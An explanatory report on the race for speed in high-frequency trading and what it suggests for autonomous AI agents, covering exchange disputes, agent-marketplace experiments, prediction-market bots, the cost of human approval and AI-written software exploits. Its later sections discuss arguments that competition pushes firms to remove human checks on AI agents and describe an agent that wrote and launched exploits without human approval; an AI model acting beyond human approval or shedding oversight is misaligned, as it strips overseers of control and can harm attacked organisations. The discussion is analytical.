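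Firms gain by starting to send an order early because Eurex's network switches forward a message as soon as its first bytes arrive. Those bytes hold the firm's place in the queue while it decides whether to trade. For a time, unwanted orders went through to the trading system, which had to process them. In July 2020 Eurex gave firms a dummy address for such orders and put a marker near the start of its messages to show which ones report a trade or a change in the spread. If the marker shows that a message is of no interest, a firm can redirect a partly sent order to the dummy address, and the switch discards it. Deutsche Börse reports that far fewer messages reached its matching engines afterwards.

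In February 2025, around ten firms had reaction times within 43 nanoseconds of the minimum that Eurex's equipment allows. Eurex keeps the firms' cables equal in length to within 35 centimetres, a distance a signal travels in 1.75 nanoseconds.

### The dispute over spoiled orders

Mosaic Finance, a Paris trading firm, accused rivals of starting to send orders before any news arrived. Every message on Eurex's network begins with eight bytes that only alert the receiver and take 6.4 nanoseconds to send. Mosaic alleged that some firms streamed millions of malformed fragments per second so that, when news arrived, they could turn the fragment already under way into a real order. Celent, a consultancy, compares this to keeping a hand on a game show buzzer with no obligation to answer.

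Eurex limited each connection to 30,000 complete messages a second but did not count fragments. Mosaic tried the technique itself over ten sessions in April and May 2024. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Mosaic said its orders then arrived first 28% of the time instead of 7% in futures on the DAX, Germany's main share index. The claimed advantage was 3.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about a metre. Mosaic put its lost revenue at €75 million a year.

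These claims come from a firm with money at stake. The €75 million is also an extrapolation from ten sessions to all of Mosaic's strategies, and the gain would shrink if every rival did the same. Eurex denied any irregular traffic and said starting orders early was permitted within its limits. A former developer at Optiver, a large Dutch trading firm, told Global Trading that his colleagues had known they could spoil a message at the last moment but thought it would break the rules. He left in 2018, so he could not speak about later practice.

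No court or regulator has ruled on the substance of the dispute. In December 2024 a court in Wiesbaden held that Mosaic had no standing to make the state supervisor intervene, and in February 2025 Mosaic complained to the European markets regulator.

Eurex then announced in a circular (Eurex, 2025) that from 20 April 2026 its existing limits would cover fragments as well as complete messages. Eurex also stated that it had let firms send custom signal patterns to reduce delay and had set no specific limit on them, which supports part of Mosaic's account. The circular doesn't show that anyone broke the rules or that Mosaic lost €75 million.

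Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* considered the new limit an effective ban, which Eurex denied. Arithmetic supports the participants' view. If each fragment gives a head start of 6.4 nanoseconds, 30,000 fragments cover about 0.02% of a second, so a firm would have to guess almost exactly when the news was coming.

### How close together orders now arrive

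In Chicago, the CME's public data feed shows when its matching engine began to process each transaction. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* used those times to study the CME's future on the Nasdaq-100 share index in 2025 and early 2026. About one transaction in six began less than 7.5 microseconds after the one before. In the closest 1% of cases the gap was 0.18 microseconds or less, which means the next order was already waiting when the engine finished the previous one. The feed does not give the orders' arrival times, so they may have arrived even closer together.

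A transaction typically took about 100 microseconds to get from the CME's matching engine to its public feed, and about 900 in the busiest bursts. These delays are more than a thousand times as long as the fastest chips need to respond. But every firm waits for the same feed, so a firm with a faster chip can still reply first.

Most of the very short gaps separate ordinary new offers and cancellations. When the next event came within 16 microseconds of a trade, it was another trade 12% of the time, compared with 2% when it came 0.1 to 1 millisecond later. Cancellations were also more common after the short gaps. Races would produce this pattern, but the feed omits the losers' orders, so it can't be used to count them. Eurex sells a more detailed file with arrival times in nanoseconds, but it too covers only orders that changed the public order book.

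### Hollow fibre and shortwave radio

Over longer distances, firms could still save microseconds or even milliseconds. Hollow-core fibre carries light through air or gas instead of glass, almost as fast as it travels in open air. Light crosses a 10-kilometre link in about 33 microseconds, compared with 49 in ordinary fibre. Early versions were expensive and lost signal quickly, so trading networks mainly used them for short stretches, such as from the last radio tower to the exchange's building.

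Even with hollow-core fibre, Spread Networks would have been slower than the best microwave network of 2012. Light in a hollow core would take about 4.4 milliseconds to travel the company's 825-mile route, while the microwave network needed less than 4.2 because its towers stood in a straighter line. Hollow-core fibre no longer depends on traders, since Microsoft bought Lumenisity, a British maker of the fibre, in 2022 to connect its data centres.

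Shortwave radio can cross an ocean, which microwave towers cannot do, because the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, reflects shortwave signals back to the ground far beyond the horizon. London is about 6,350 kilometres from Chicago. A signal that makes the trip in three bounces off a layer 300 kilometres up travels about 6% further than the direct distance and takes 22.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 milliseconds for light in a perfectly straight glass fibre.

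Shortwave carries very little data, and reception varies with the time of day and solar activity, but a few bits are enough to signal that a price in Chicago has gone up. Radio spectrum is also scarce, and firms have gone to court over it. Global Trading reports that Skywave Networks sued the trading firms Virtu and Jump Trading, alleging fraud in the use of experimental shortwave licences, and that both firms dispute the allegation.

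Stephane Tyc, who runs the microwave company McKay Brothers, told Global Trading that an FPGA might save nanoseconds while good transport can save milliseconds. His company sells transport, but the figures support his claim. Shortwave could save 8.5 milliseconds between Chicago and London, which is about 100,000 times as long as an 84-nanosecond response.

### Fifty milliseconds for $100,000 a month

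In July 2026 Trump Media and Technology Group, which runs the social network Truth Social, announced that it would sell trading firms a new kind of head start, a feed of posts from its ten most influential accounts, including Donald Trump's. The feed was due to start on 1 August, according to Dawn's *Truth Social to sell trading firms 'fastest' access to Trump's posts*. The price is $100,000 a month, or $60,000 for firms that commit for several years.

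The posts can move prices sharply. The Wall Street Journal's *How Wall Street’s Bots Are Cashing in on Trump’s Truth Social Posts* looked at the minute after each of two posts about Iran in June 2026. Investors traded more than two million shares in those minutes, and almost two dozen energy and industrial stocks moved by more than 2%. On 11 June, for example, shares of energy and defence companies fell steeply after Trump wrote that he was cancelling strikes planned for that evening.

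Trump Media officials put the feed's advantage at 50 milliseconds. A person takes about four times as long to press a button, so only a program could use that lead. Trump Media said that firms had relied on "manual monitoring", but its spokesperson also complained that they had been copying posts automatically for months, and traders told The Wall Street Journal that many large firms already had programs watching the site. The feed therefore mainly helps one program beat another. A subscriber's program could cancel an offer to buy oil futures and sell instead before a rival's program had received the post.

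The Standard's *Bloomberg, two trading firms agree to pay Trump's Truth Social*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, identified the trading firms Jump and Susquehanna and the data company Bloomberg as customers. All three declined to comment. Trump Media told investors in August that it had signed more than ten agreements, which Reuters could not confirm. Ten customers at these prices would bring in $7 million to $12 million a year.

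As with Stockholm's faster connections, a subscriber gains no lead over rivals that also subscribe but would fall behind them if it cancelled. The feed costs at least $720,000 a year, so smaller market makers may go without it and leave their quotes exposed to faster traders. It is therefore less likely than McKay Brothers' cheap microwave price data to reduce investors' costs.

Selling news early to traders has a precedent. Thomson Reuters sold some clients a two-second head start on the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence, and stopped in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general. Trump Media says its feed delivers posts when they become public, not before. A lawyer quoted by Dawn thought a platform could legally offer such tiers of access. Two Democratic senators have asked the SEC to investigate. Intercept Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation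 are suing to stop the White House from posting official announcements only on Truth Social while the feed exists.

Trump is the sole beneficiary of a trust that owns 41% of Trump Media. Exchanges earn money from the speed race by selling connections, but they do not write the news that traders race to act on.

### The lean years

The race for nanoseconds began while the business was shrinking. Tabb Group, a consultancy, estimated that HFT firms' revenue from trading US shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to less than $1 billion in 2017. Most of the firms were private, so these figures are rough.

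Much of the fall in revenue probably came from calmer markets, which reduce the profit from being fastest in Cramton and colleagues' model. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, averaged about 31 in 2009 and 11 in 2017. The number of shares traded each day also fell by about a third. Lower revenue in those years therefore doesn't mean speed had stopped deciding who won.

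Many firms merged or were sold. Profit at GETCO, one of the largest HFT firms of the 2000s, fell from about $430 million in 2008 to about $16 million in 2012, and in 2013 it merged with Knight to form KCG. Virtu bought KCG for about $1.4 billion in July 2017. That year the Chicago firm DRW also bought RGM Advisors, an early HFT firm from Texas. Hudson River Trading bought Sun Trading soon afterwards.

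Revenue recovered when markets became turbulent. Virtu, which publishes its accounts, took in $3.2 billion in 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and $2.3 billion in 2023. The drop of almost 30% gives some idea of how much volatility matters to such a firm, although private investors also traded unusually heavily in 2020.

### What the largest firms earn money from

In 2024 Jane Street made $20.5 billion from trading, nearly twice as much as the year before. Citadel Securities made $9.7 billion and Hudson River Trading almost $8 billion. All three firms are private, and these figures come from press reports, often based on documents the firms had shown to lenders. None of the figures separates fast-trading income from other income.

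Volatility alone cannot explain these sums, because the VIX averaged about 16 in 2024, roughly half its level in 2009 or 2020. Volatility did help in spring 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled markets and Jane Street made $10.1 billion in three months.

Winning races cannot explain most of Jane Street's 2024 revenue. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that all the races on the world's stock exchanges were worth up to $7 billion in 2020, within a wide range. Winning all of them would have earned Jane Street only about a third of its 2024 revenue. The true limit is higher, because the estimate omits futures, bonds and currencies, and share trading has grown since 2020. But even the leading firm in London won only about a fifth of the races there.

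Jane Street became known for trading exchange-traded funds, including funds that hold bonds or foreign shares. A trader who quotes a price for such a fund has to estimate what its holdings are worth when many of them have not traded for hours, and may have to keep the position for some time. This takes good models and a lot of capital, and by 2024 Jane Street had more than $20 billion of its own capital.

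A case in India shows how large such positions can be. In July 2025 the country's securities regulator accused Jane Street of pushing up bank share prices in the morning to profit from options on a share index later in the day. It calculated that the firm had made more than $4 billion in India in a little over two years. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and said it had been trading on ordinary price differences. On either account, the positions lasted for hours and so did not depend on nanosecond speed.

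In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp compared fast reactions with good predictions more directly. They studied the Euro Stoxx 50 future, a contract on an index of large euro-area companies, from January to August 2025, and sorted orders and trades by how soon they followed an earlier trade.

| Group | Typical response | Activity | How well its orders matched the price 15 seconds later |
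|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable chips | 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds | about six times that of fast software | about as well as slower traders' |
| Fast software | 4.4 to 4.8 microseconds | steady | best of the three |
| Everyone else | 107 to 218 milliseconds | varied most | about as well as the chips' |

Software that responded 40 times more slowly than the chips was better at predicting prices, presumably because it had time to use a more complicated model. The evidence is suggestive at best. The score depends on how the price moved between the earlier trade and the response, and it can hardly move in a tenth of a microsecond, so the test may be biased against the chips. The groups also consist of orders, not firms, and one firm may use both kinds of technology. One of the economists works for Deutsche Börse, which sells the timestamps they used.

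A large firm can combine the two approaches. Artificial neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, are generally too slow for the quickest decisions, but a firm can run them on banks of graphics processors to forecast prices and then load the results into an FPGA as simple rules. Global Trading quotes a sales director at the chipmaker AMD who already sees a new latency race involving AI. AMD sells chips for both purposes, so it would gain from such a race.

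### What became of the early leaders

The next table covers five firms. Their revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Virtu's is measured before it pays exchanges and brokers. After most of those payments, Virtu's trading income in 2024 was about $1.6 billion.

| Firm | Around 2010 | Afterwards | Revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GETCO | one of the largest HFT firms | merged with Knight in 2013, and Virtu bought the combined company in 2017 | none of its own |
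| Virtu | a fast market maker in many countries | sold shares to the public in 2015 and bought two large rivals | $2.9 billion |
| Jump Trading | one of the leading fast firms in futures | built radio links and moved into cryptocurrencies | not published |
| Hudson River Trading | a fast automated trader of shares | invested heavily in prediction and held positions for longer | almost $8 billion |
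| Jane Street | a specialist in exchange-traded funds | expanded into bonds and options | $20.5 billion |

GETCO's history is the clearest evidence that a speed lead does not compound. It had early profits, good engineers and a strong position in several markets, yet most of its profit disappeared within four years. Rivals could buy similar equipment, and GETCO had to keep spending whether or not prices moved.

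Virtu did better, but much of its growth came from acquisitions. Buying KCG gave it Knight's old business of filling orders for retail brokers. Firms win customers in that business by offering good prices and reliable service, and don't have to beat rivals to stale quotes. Jump has stayed closest to the original race. It bought a former military radio tower in Belgium in 2012 to carry prices between London and Frankfurt, and in 2026 it was reportedly paying to receive Trump's posts. Its profits are unknown, so we can't tell how profitable this has been.

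Hudson River Trading best fits the idea that early speed leads to lasting success, since it was fast early on and is now one of the largest earners. Its early profits may have paid for the researchers and computers that came later. But the firm changed how it spent its money, so speed alone was not enough to keep it on top. Jane Street grew larger still without having led the race for speed, so there were other ways to get there.

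Five well-known firms are a small sample, and many early HFT firms closed without publishing accounts. The persistent leaders in Sweden suggest that a speed advantage can last for a while if a firm keeps paying for it. A firm that keeps its profits as capital can also take larger positions the next year, even if its rivals have caught up in speed.

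## The case applied to AI agents, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology and statistics, published an essay called *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, in his terms, only supplies answers and leaves a person to decide what to do with them, while an agent AI acts on its own conclusions. Branwen argued that competition would push tools into becoming agents, in reply to people worried about dangerous AI who had suggested building only tools. In trading, for example, a share may be worth buying for only a few microseconds. The opportunity will have gone before anyone can read advice about it, so the system's owner wants it to make the trade itself.

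Speed is only part of his economic argument. Having a person approve every action also costs money and limits the number of actions. A company that removes the person can do more for less, and its rivals must follow or lose business. One developer's decision to build only tools therefore changes little unless nearly all the others do the same.

Branwen also argues that agents should learn better than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. In time it should give better answers than a tool does, so even a company that wanted only advice would have a reason to build an agent. Critics have objected that modern AI gets most of its ability from training on fixed collections of data, with the agent as a fairly thin layer on top. That objection weakens the argument about learning but not the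 economic one.

In the essay, Branwen uses trading as one illustration, alongside military drones and photo searches, but the argument does not depend on it.

### Flash wars and competitive pressure

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, draws much more heavily on the trading precedent. In *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, he uses the Flash Crash to explain how a "flash war" might start. Each country wants its weapons to react before the enemy's, so it gives them more freedom to act without permission. Each country also keeps its weapons' programming secret, so nobody can test beforehand how rival systems will interact. A mistaken shot could then set off a series of automatic replies before any commander understood what was happening.

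In this argument, even careful commanders may choose automation knowing that it raises the risk of an accident, because they expect to lose if they wait for a person to decide. Scharre also points out that exchanges could stop trading and cancel some of the worst trades, whereas no referee can pause a war. He uses trading as evidence about accidents and escalation, and his argument doesn't depend on how much the fastest firms earned.

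In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, argues more broadly that AI systems could evolve by natural selection. This requires variation, a way of passing on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies will try many of them, copy the profitable ones and drop the rest. If human checks slow a system down, versions with fewer checks will tend to spread. People could lose control through many sensible business decisions, without anyone intending it.

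*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside the same year, applies this to companies and armies. Its best-known examples of competition overriding safety are the Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 Max, a car and an airliner whose makers hurried to match a rival. Neither paper relies much on trading, and their historical support comes mostly from industries where people made the dangerous decisions slowly.

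### Newer versions of the comparison

An online essay called *The HFT Economy* draws almost all its evidence from trading. It opens with Goldman Sachs, which paid $6.5 billion in September 2000 for Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, the largest specialist firm on the NYSE. Within a decade, the investment was largely worthless. The essay predicts that the wider economy will follow trading into permanent competition over technology. Its argument is strongest as a warning to established companies that a business can look secure and profitable until machines remove customers' need for it. However, the Goldman example involves machines replacing people rather than faster machines beating slower ones.

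In her 2026 survey of market design, Aldridge draws a different lesson from the same history, one that concerns the rules of a market more than its traders. She argues that batch auctions can neutralise a speed race without banning speed, and then asks what rule should decide between AI agents competing for the same scarce resource.

She supports this with a laboratory result from 1993, in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated traders that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The simulated market captured almost as much of the possible gain from trade as one with human traders. If good rules can get this much out of random bids, the rules may matter more than how clever the agents are. Aldridge adds that the result assumes traders make independent mistakes. Agents that run on the same AI model may all make the same mistake at once.

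### A marketplace where the first reply wins

The most direct evidence about speed among AI agents comes from a Microsoft experiment reported in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The experiment simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. All of them ran on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

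The customers wanted Mexican food or building work. Each asked for one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating or live music. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and the agent was told to find the cheapest business that did so. The experiment tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and smaller models that anyone can download.

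Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and seldom accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each took the first proposal every time in at least one market. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 in the building market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference.

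Buyers in this marketplace habitually favored the earliest offer, although no rule required it. The effect was the same as that of an exchange's price-time priority, since a business that replied second usually got nothing. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could end up in an arms race over response times and neglect their prices and products.

The experiment does not show how much customers lost through this habit. The results are acceptance rates by order of arrival, so they don't show how much better a late proposal would have to be to win. If the competing proposals were equally good, customers lost nothing by taking the first. The samples may also have been small, since 60% and 13.3% match nine and two choices out of 15.

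A related test suggests that this habit can leave customers worse off. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list made an unsuitable early proposal more likely, and the agents then accepted it.

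### Do newer models still take the first offer?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the arrival-order test on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence, from *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), concerns the order of options in a list. The study gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order reversed. Five models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. All five were small, with at most about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The choices of the other 23, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, depended to varying degrees on what the hotels offered.

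These agents saw all the hotels at once, so the result doesn't show whether they would have waited for a second proposal. The leading models in Microsoft's experiment also handled lists well, yet they took the first proposal to arrive. A marketplace could therefore collect proposals for a few seconds and show them together, much as a batch auction does with orders.

Early offers can also affect prices. In the simulated trading of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced the other side's opening offers, although those traders did not have to match it. A seller that made a high first offer might therefore get a better deal, even from a buyer that then bargained.

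In other settings, waiting is an advantage. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) placed three AI traders in each market and gave each private hints about the answer to a question. The third to trade earned significantly more than the second, and an obvious explanation is that it had seen more of the others' trades.

A more capable model can also be an advantage. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell volunteers' belongings in four parallel markets. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and two mixed it with the smaller Haiku. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't notice. All the agents could close deals without checking with anyone, so the experiment cannot show how much this freedom helped.

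### What automated traders earn on prediction markets

Prediction markets offer real-money evidence because programs still trade there alongside private individuals. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the market's estimate of the event's probability.

According to research summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, automated traders on the largest of these markets picked the right side 49.9% of the time. They were still the only group to make money, about $133 million in total, because they traded at better prices. For example, a program that buys 1,000 contracts at 48 cents each spends $480 and receives $499 if 499 of them pay out $1. A person who buys 1,000 contracts at 85 cents each and is right 80% of the time spends $850 and receives $800.

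A Bloomberg News analysis, published by The Edge Singapore in April 2026, found a similar pattern on Polymarket, the largest prediction market by trading volume. More than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025, almost twice the number that had made at least $1,000. A small number of accounts that looked automated took most of the profits, and everyone else lost a combined $131 million. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that bots were 5% of the accounts and did 75% of the trading.

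On Kalshi, a US competitor, results closely follow the amount of trading. The figures below cover its election markets and come from *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026).

| Trades per person | Share of users | Share of money traded | Result per $100 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | $55.90 loss |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | $9.60 loss |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | $9.50 loss |
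| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | $1.60 loss |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | $1.50 gain |

A trader with more than 5,000 trades probably uses a program, but might just watch the market all day. People who write trading programs may also have more skill and money than other traders, so the gap does not measure the value of automation alone.

Traders earn some of the profits by being patient. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. A program has an advantage at posting offers because it can update them around the clock, but a person can post them too.

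Some of the profits also come from spotting inconsistent prices. If the contracts on every possible winner of an election cost less than $1 in total, a trader can buy them all and be sure of a profit. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found that the most successful account using such strategies on Polymarket had made about $2 million, and that several of the largest players behaved like bots.

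These programs are different from AI agents that reason about the news. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models traded with real money from 9 February to 9 March without needing a person's approval for each trade, yet they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The loss on Polymarket may have been smaller because the models could choose their own markets there. A month is too short to rank the models.

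Bots also look less profitable after costs. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) examined arbitrage and similar bots on three blockchains. On Base, one of the three, 82% of bots were profitable counting only successful transactions, but only 28% were after including the cost of unsuccessful ones. Among the bots that sent speculative arbitrage transactions on Base, the same adjustment reduced the number in profit from 7,774 to 2,454.

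### How Polymarket responded

Polymarket's shortest contracts let people bet on whether the price of a cryptocurrency will rise or fall in the next few minutes. The odds lagged slightly behind prices on the big cryptocurrency exchanges, and Polymarket charged no trading fees. Bots watched the exchanges and bought at the old odds, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*. Share traders had sniped stale quotes in the same way for years.

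Polymarket responded by charging a fee to anyone who accepted a standing offer in its 15-minute markets. A fee makes sniping unprofitable when it exceeds the profit from a stale quote, but other traders who want to buy immediately also pay it. Dune's *Polymarket fast markets* dates Polymarket's first fees to 7 January 2026 and puts the income at $24 million in three months, though the income alone does not show how much sniping fell. Like Arbitrum, Polymarket controlled its own rules and made money by changing them.

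Polymarket also adopted a speed bump. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* describes a 250-millisecond delay on orders that accept someone else's offer, similar to the one-sided delay the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed. Traders cannot withdraw an order during the delay. Without that lock, a bot could send an order, then watch the price of Bitcoin and cancel if it moved the wrong way.

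### Pauses, limits and names for AI agents

Several researchers want to give AI agents safeguards like those exchanges use, before agents do much of the world's buying and selling. The most developed proposal is *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They describe a "sandbox economy", a market in which agents deal with one another, and ask how easily trouble inside it could spread to the human economy. A strong boundary would contain a crash. They also discuss auctions for sharing resources fairly and ways of holding agents and their owners accountable.

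Tomašev and colleagues doubt that this boundary will appear by itself. They expect a large agent economy to emerge unplanned and closely linked to the human one. A strict boundary would also make agents less useful, since an agent that cannot spend real money cannot book a flight. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, proposes automatic circuit breakers among other controls. An exchange can base a circuit breaker on a price, but a market in which agents negotiate thousands of different services has no single number to monitor.

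Identification has gone furthest in practice. An exchange can shut out a faulty firm because it knows who sent each order. Aldridge describes ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025 that would give each AI agent an identity on a blockchain, with a public record of clients' feedback and independent checks. Other new standards let agents use outside software and make payments. She points out that none of these standards settles which agent gets something when many want it.

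Aldridge's own proposal is to match agents with products according to what each agent says it values, so that their order of arrival doesn't matter. She tested the method in 100 simulated markets. On average, it left 15.6% of agents worse off than under random allocation, compared with 50.3% when the products were handed out at random. But the conditions for its fairness guarantee failed an initial check in 78 of the markets, and agents could sometimes gain by misreporting what they wanted. Letting the agents choose one after another worked about as well. Aldridge also works for a company developing another design from her survey, a trading system that hides orders until they trade.

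She is also cautious about copying batch auctions. After Taiwan's stock exchange dropped them in 2020, shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, and their prices reflected information better. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Agents might face the same trade-off if a marketplace made them wait for one another.

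Bansal and colleagues suggest that people should keep control of high-stakes purchases while agents do the searching and comparing. That would be easier for a buyer than for a seller. A customer can take a minute to approve a payment. But if a restaurant owner has to approve every proposal, the restaurant's proposals will arrive after the automatic ones, and in the researchers' experiment the buyer's agent had usually chosen by then.

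## Where the comparison with AI autonomy holds and where it fails

How much a business loses by waiting for human approval depends on the work. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, a restaurant owner who checked every proposal would usually have lost the customer to a competitor that replied automatically. An architect could spend a few minutes checking a floor plan drafted by an AI agent and lose nothing, because clients do not hire whoever sends the first plan. Share trading had five features that made a delay of even a few microseconds expensive.

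### Why tiny leads paid in trading

On the exchange, the first order to arrive won the whole prize. If customers instead pay for each finished piece of work, a firm that works 1% faster earns only about 1% more than its rival.

The right action was also obvious. When the Chicago future jumped, buying the fund at its old price was correct whatever the buyer thought of the companies in it. When the right action takes judgement, a few more minutes of thought can be worth more than a few minutes' lead. For example, an agent reviewing a contract gains nothing by returning it six minutes early if it missed a clause.

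Trading firms learned within seconds whether a trade had worked. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the fund manager Renaissance Technologies, as saying that his firm was right 50.75% of the time. It takes about 17,000 independent trades to show that a record like that is unlikely to be luck. A firm that makes 11,000 trades a day reaches that number within two days, but an AI agent that picks one supplier a week would need more than 300 years. When results come slowly, a firm that has stopped checking its agents' decisions may take a long time to notice that those decisions have got worse.

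Trading firms raced for an opportunity about once a minute in each large London share. A firm that won a fifth of thousands of races a day earned a fairly steady income, which could pay for fast equipment. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning each of five big contests a year would win none of them in about one year out of three, so it could spend money on speed and get nothing back.

Finally, a single mistake in high-frequency trading usually cost little. The average London race was worth £2, and a winner that had misread the signal typically lost a similarly small sum. Knight Capital's losses were large because nothing limited how often its program could repeat a mistake. In other work, a single action can cause a large loss. If an AI agent earns £2 per action but causes a £1 million loss once in 100,000 actions, it loses £8 per action on average, however fast it is.

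### What six minutes of approval cost

Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to finish a task worth $100, and a person then takes six minutes to approve the result. A rival has an equally good agent and no approval step.

The case closest to the stock exchange is one in which the client pays only the first firm to finish. The rival delivers after 60 minutes and the firm that keeps approval delivers after 66, so the second firm loses every time. It would still lose if approval took only six seconds.

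The firm that kept approval loses every contest only because both agents always take exactly an hour. If each agent's time varied with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, it would win about 39% of contests. With a standard deviation of three minutes, it would win about 8%. A small delay therefore matters most when rivals' times are nearly identical, as they were among the fastest trading firms.

If the client pays for every finished task and the agent sits idle during approval, the firm completes about 7.3 tasks in an eight-hour day, 9% fewer than its rival's eight. If the agent starts the next task while it waits, the firm also completes about eight tasks a day, although each result arrives six minutes later.

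The reviewer's time then becomes the limit. One person who spends six minutes on each task can keep up with ten agents that each finish one task an hour. With eleven agents, each hour brings 66 minutes of reviewing, so the backlog grows by six minutes an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, a new result waits about 48 minutes for review.

Approval also prevents some losses, and we can work out how large these must be to repay the delay when the agent sits idle. Let v be the value of a finished task, x the average loss per task from mistakes if nobody checks, and A the part of that loss that approval prevents. Without approval, the firm earns v − x every 60 minutes. With approval, it earns v − x + A every 66 minutes. Approval pays if

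A > (6/60) · (v − x)

For a $100 task and a reviewer who catches every mistake, approval breaks even when it prevents an average loss of $9.09 per task. If one task in 100 goes wrong, approval is worth the delay when each mistake would cost more than $909.

| What the client pays for | Average loss per task that approval must prevent | Cost of each mistake, if one task in 100 goes wrong | Cost of each mistake, if one task in 1,000 goes wrong |
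|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first to finish | over $100 | over $10,000 | over $100,000 |
| Every task, and the agent waits | over $9.09 | over $909 | over $9,090 |
| Every task, and the agent works on | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing |

In the top row, the firm that keeps approval never wins, so it does better than its rival only if the winner loses money on average.

The table leaves out the reviewer's pay. At $60 an hour, six minutes of the reviewer's time costs $6, which raises the average loss that approval must prevent to $14.55 if the agent waits and $6 if it keeps working. Reviewers also miss some mistakes. If a reviewer catches only half of them, approval makes up for the delay in the middle row only if each mistake costs more than $1,667.

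Approval reduces a firm's output by a larger share when its agents are faster. If an agent's time per task fell from 60 minutes to six and approval still took six, approval would halve the firm's output. To be worthwhile, approval would then have to prevent losses worth half the value of each task. The firm could lose less output by checking only the riskiest tasks. With hour-long tasks, checking one in ten would cut output by about 1%.

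### Attackers and defenders race to a software flaw

Computer security is one of the clearest cases outside trading where a delay can decide who wins. When a software maker publishes a patch that corrects a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. They then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and try it on machines that still run the old version. A machine's owner has to install the patch before an attacker tries the exploit on it.

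AI has made it much faster for attackers to build exploits. Anthropic gave one of its models, Mythos Preview, 18 patches for part of the Firefox browser. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, the model produced eight working exploits in about twelve hours. The first was ready within an hour of the patch becoming public, 18 days before the corrected version of Firefox came out. In a 2020 analysis, attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

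Similar results have come from outside Anthropic. *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a commentary in SC Media, describes how the writer's team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to turn a patch for the website software Drupal into an exploit in 51 minutes, with a person helping when the agent got stuck. He estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

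Attackers have begun to use such systems. In August 2026 the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, warned of a flaw, and an attacker started work on it four days later. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that the attacker first broke in less than four hours after starting and eventually got into at least 440 installations at 395 organisations. In November Google described a server running a system it calls exploit_agent, which compared software versions, wrote exploits and launched them without waiting for a person's approval. Google did not show that every exploit worked.

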